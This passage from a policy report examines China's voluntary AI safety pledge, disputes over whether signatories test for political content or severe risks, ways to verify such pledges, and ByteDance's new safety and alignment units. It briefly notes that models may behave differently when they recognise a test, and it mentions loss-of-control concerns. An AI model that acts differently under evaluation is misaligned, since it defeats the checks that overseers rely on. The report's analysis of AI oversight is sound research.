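Singer acknowledged that the Chinese text lacks the red lines in the Seoul commitments. He suggested that Beijing wanted AI to boost the economy and was wary of seeming to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also thought the pledge might foreshadow law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and a joint industry pledge, which became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

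Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, replied in mid-2025 that this consensus was partly imagined. He cited the national standard behind the filing system, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the seventeen signatories had input into the standard, which had been in preparation since February 2024, so in his view they knew what regulators meant by safety when they signed. Colville also examined sample test questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped write. In them, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China counts as a possible security risk.

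The text of the pledge fits Singer's account better. None of the six commitments mentions political content, and several closely match promises made in Seoul. But the pledge lets companies decide which harms to test for, so a company could red-team a model almost entirely for forbidden political answers and still claim to have kept the second commitment.

Colville's evidence is about how companies are likely to fill that gap, and Volcano Engine's white paper partly supports him. The company bases its question banks on the national standard and puts political content first when it cleans training data. But the standard also covers risks that are widely recognised outside China, as CSET noted of its 2024 forerunner.

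Colville also tried three Chinese models, asking each in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 recommended none and described the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. These answers are decent evidence of political control, but they don't show whether the companies also test for dangers such as cyberattacks.

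Colville did not test Doubao, and the three models he did test did not all respond alike. A researcher could put the same question several times to the Doubao app and to the model sold through Volcano Engine. If only the app avoided the question, the likely cause would be the app's own instructions or filters.

Since then, Chinese institutions have paid more attention to severe risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a new standards roadmap showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. President Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in his speech at WAIC 2026. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of the risk specifically in connection with AI, but it did not necessarily mean that China's leaders shared the international safety community's worries about alignment.

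Priorities also differ within China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Singer's case for convergence is therefore stronger than it was in January 2025, but outsiders can still infer little from a company's signature about which dangers it tests for.

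### Disagreement over the disclosures

Concordia AI called the July 2025 disclosures "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into individual companies' safety practices. Its judgment carries some weight because it is not hostile to the scheme. It works with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, and it took the 2025 Framework as a sign that CAICT was still actively promoting the pledge.

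CAICT presents the same disclosures as concrete action that puts safety governance into practice. Eighteen companies did do something the pledge asked of them, but CAICT has a stake in the scheme's success because it drafted the pledge and collected the material. Its praise also adds no detail about what any company did. Concordia AI's complaint matters more for judging ByteDance.

China Daily reported that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentioned the commitments by seventeen Chinese companies. This mention is not a finding that the companies have kept them.

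By October 2025 Singer was placing more emphasis on compliance. In AI Frontiers, he, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest called it a key indicator of how seriously China takes AI safety. They wrote that compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide and that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. They also noted that DeepSeek was absent from a "second round" of Chinese commitments, meaning the 2025 Framework.

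One reader called the article highly misleading. The reader wrote that the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. DeepSeek and other major companies had also just disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

The reader is probably right about the signatures, but "work plan" is an incomplete description of a text that also changed the commitments. An archived copy of the disclosure site from July 2025 could show whether DeepSeek and ByteDance took part. To judge compliance, a researcher would have to compare each company's entry with what the company did before releasing a particular model.

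### How to check a voluntary promise

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, offers a method for judging such pledges. The researchers scored 16 companies on eight promises that most of them had made in 2023, splitting the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming, for example, they checked separately whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover the named risks.

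A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers searched material published up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and did not count leaks or press reports. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

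A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have kept its promise. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. A zero would mean the same thing if someone scored AIIA's pledge. On the second commitment, for example, a company might get a point for publishing attack results for a model by its launch date. Seed2.0 Pro would probably get no point, even if ByteDance's attack team had tested it thoroughly.

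Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that fit each company's role in the supply chain and that the public can verify. AIIA's pledge does poorly on precision and fit. It calls for "realistic" baselines without defining them, and its promises are the same for phone makers, model developers and a cloud company like Volcano Engine.

The Chinese scheme does better on follow-up. The researchers suggest that companies publish a transparency report six months after making a commitment. The CAICT site appeared about seven months after the signing, whereas the White House had created no comparable mechanism. But to meet the recommendation fully, each company would need to explain what it did for each commitment and give outsiders a way to verify it.

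CAICT has proposed verifying disclosures through testing, but it acknowledges that the industry has not agreed on test methods, datasets or measures, which makes results from different institutions hard to compare. A certificate would therefore be useful only if the tester published what it had measured. An independent tester would also be more convincing than CAICT, because CAICT has a stake in the pledge.

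In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argues that a safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance, however sincere it is. She proposes replicable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. She also wants continuous checks, since models change quickly and may behave differently when they recognise a test. The tamper-evident records would be particularly useful for the Doubao app, where outsiders cannot always tell which model produced an answer.

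### The scheme since August 2025

CAICT has expanded its testing, but there is no sign that it has checked the July 2025 disclosures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the year's first batch of assessments, for which CAICT invited companies to register. If registration is voluntary, companies that expect poor results may not register.

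In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had also begun building a benchmark covering concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. A mandatory test of this kind could matter more than the pledge, but it would leave out much of what the signatories promised, including risk baselines and a responsible leader.

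WAIC 2026 took place the same month. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) describes one of its results, a plan that the industry ministry helped to guide. The plan, addressed mainly to governments, encourages countries to manage risks by category and level, and encourages work on explainability, privacy and reducing bias. No second round of company disclosures under AIIA's pledge has come to light, at the conference or since.

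On 4 November 2026, twenty organisations, including CAICT, launched a separate pledge, a self-discipline convention on AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). The article lists Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the participants, but it is unclear whether ByteDance took part.

The convention has eight measures, including stronger security, user protection and ways to verify agents. It also promotes wider use of agents in industry, so it is partly a development plan. A shared way for apps to verify agents might have prevented some of the Doubao phone's problems.

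### Judgments about ByteDance

No outside analyst appears to have assessed how well ByteDance has kept the pledge. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies in November 2025. It included DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud, but not ByteDance.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers that have published policies for severe risks. The list includes neither ByteDance nor any other mainland Chinese company. The undated list may be incomplete, because the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai had published a safety framework and was implementing it.

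In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, an article from 2026, China Economic Review summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that ByteDance and eight other Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases.

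These numbers suggest that the lack of attack results for ByteDance's recent models is normal among Chinese developers. They don't measure compliance with the pledge, because some of the releases came before December 2024 and companies may have tested models privately. The summary has no separate figure for ByteDance. A count of ByteDance's releases since the signing would be much more useful, particularly if it separated models that Volcano Engine sells from those that appear only in the Doubao app.

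In August 2026, ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety, alongside Seed and Douyin, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). In October, TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reported that Seed was setting up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, citing an account of an internal email by the Chinese news outlet The Paper.

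吕 (2026) writes in *字节跳动Seed单独设立大模型安全与对齐部门* that Yan Lin leads Seed's new department for large-model safety and alignment and reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. 吕 also writes that the department takes over the Responsible AI team and some of the Chat team, and that its remit includes the safety of agents and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026) adds that Seed is recruiting ten researchers worldwide. The Paper described the department as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026).

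This is the clearest evidence so far that ByteDance is working on dangers the national standard barely covers. It also identifies a responsible person at the division that trains the models, which the company's earlier documents did not. But the reports don't say whether Yan can delay a launch, and as of early December 2026 ByteDance does not appear to have published a safety framework that sets out when it would delay one.
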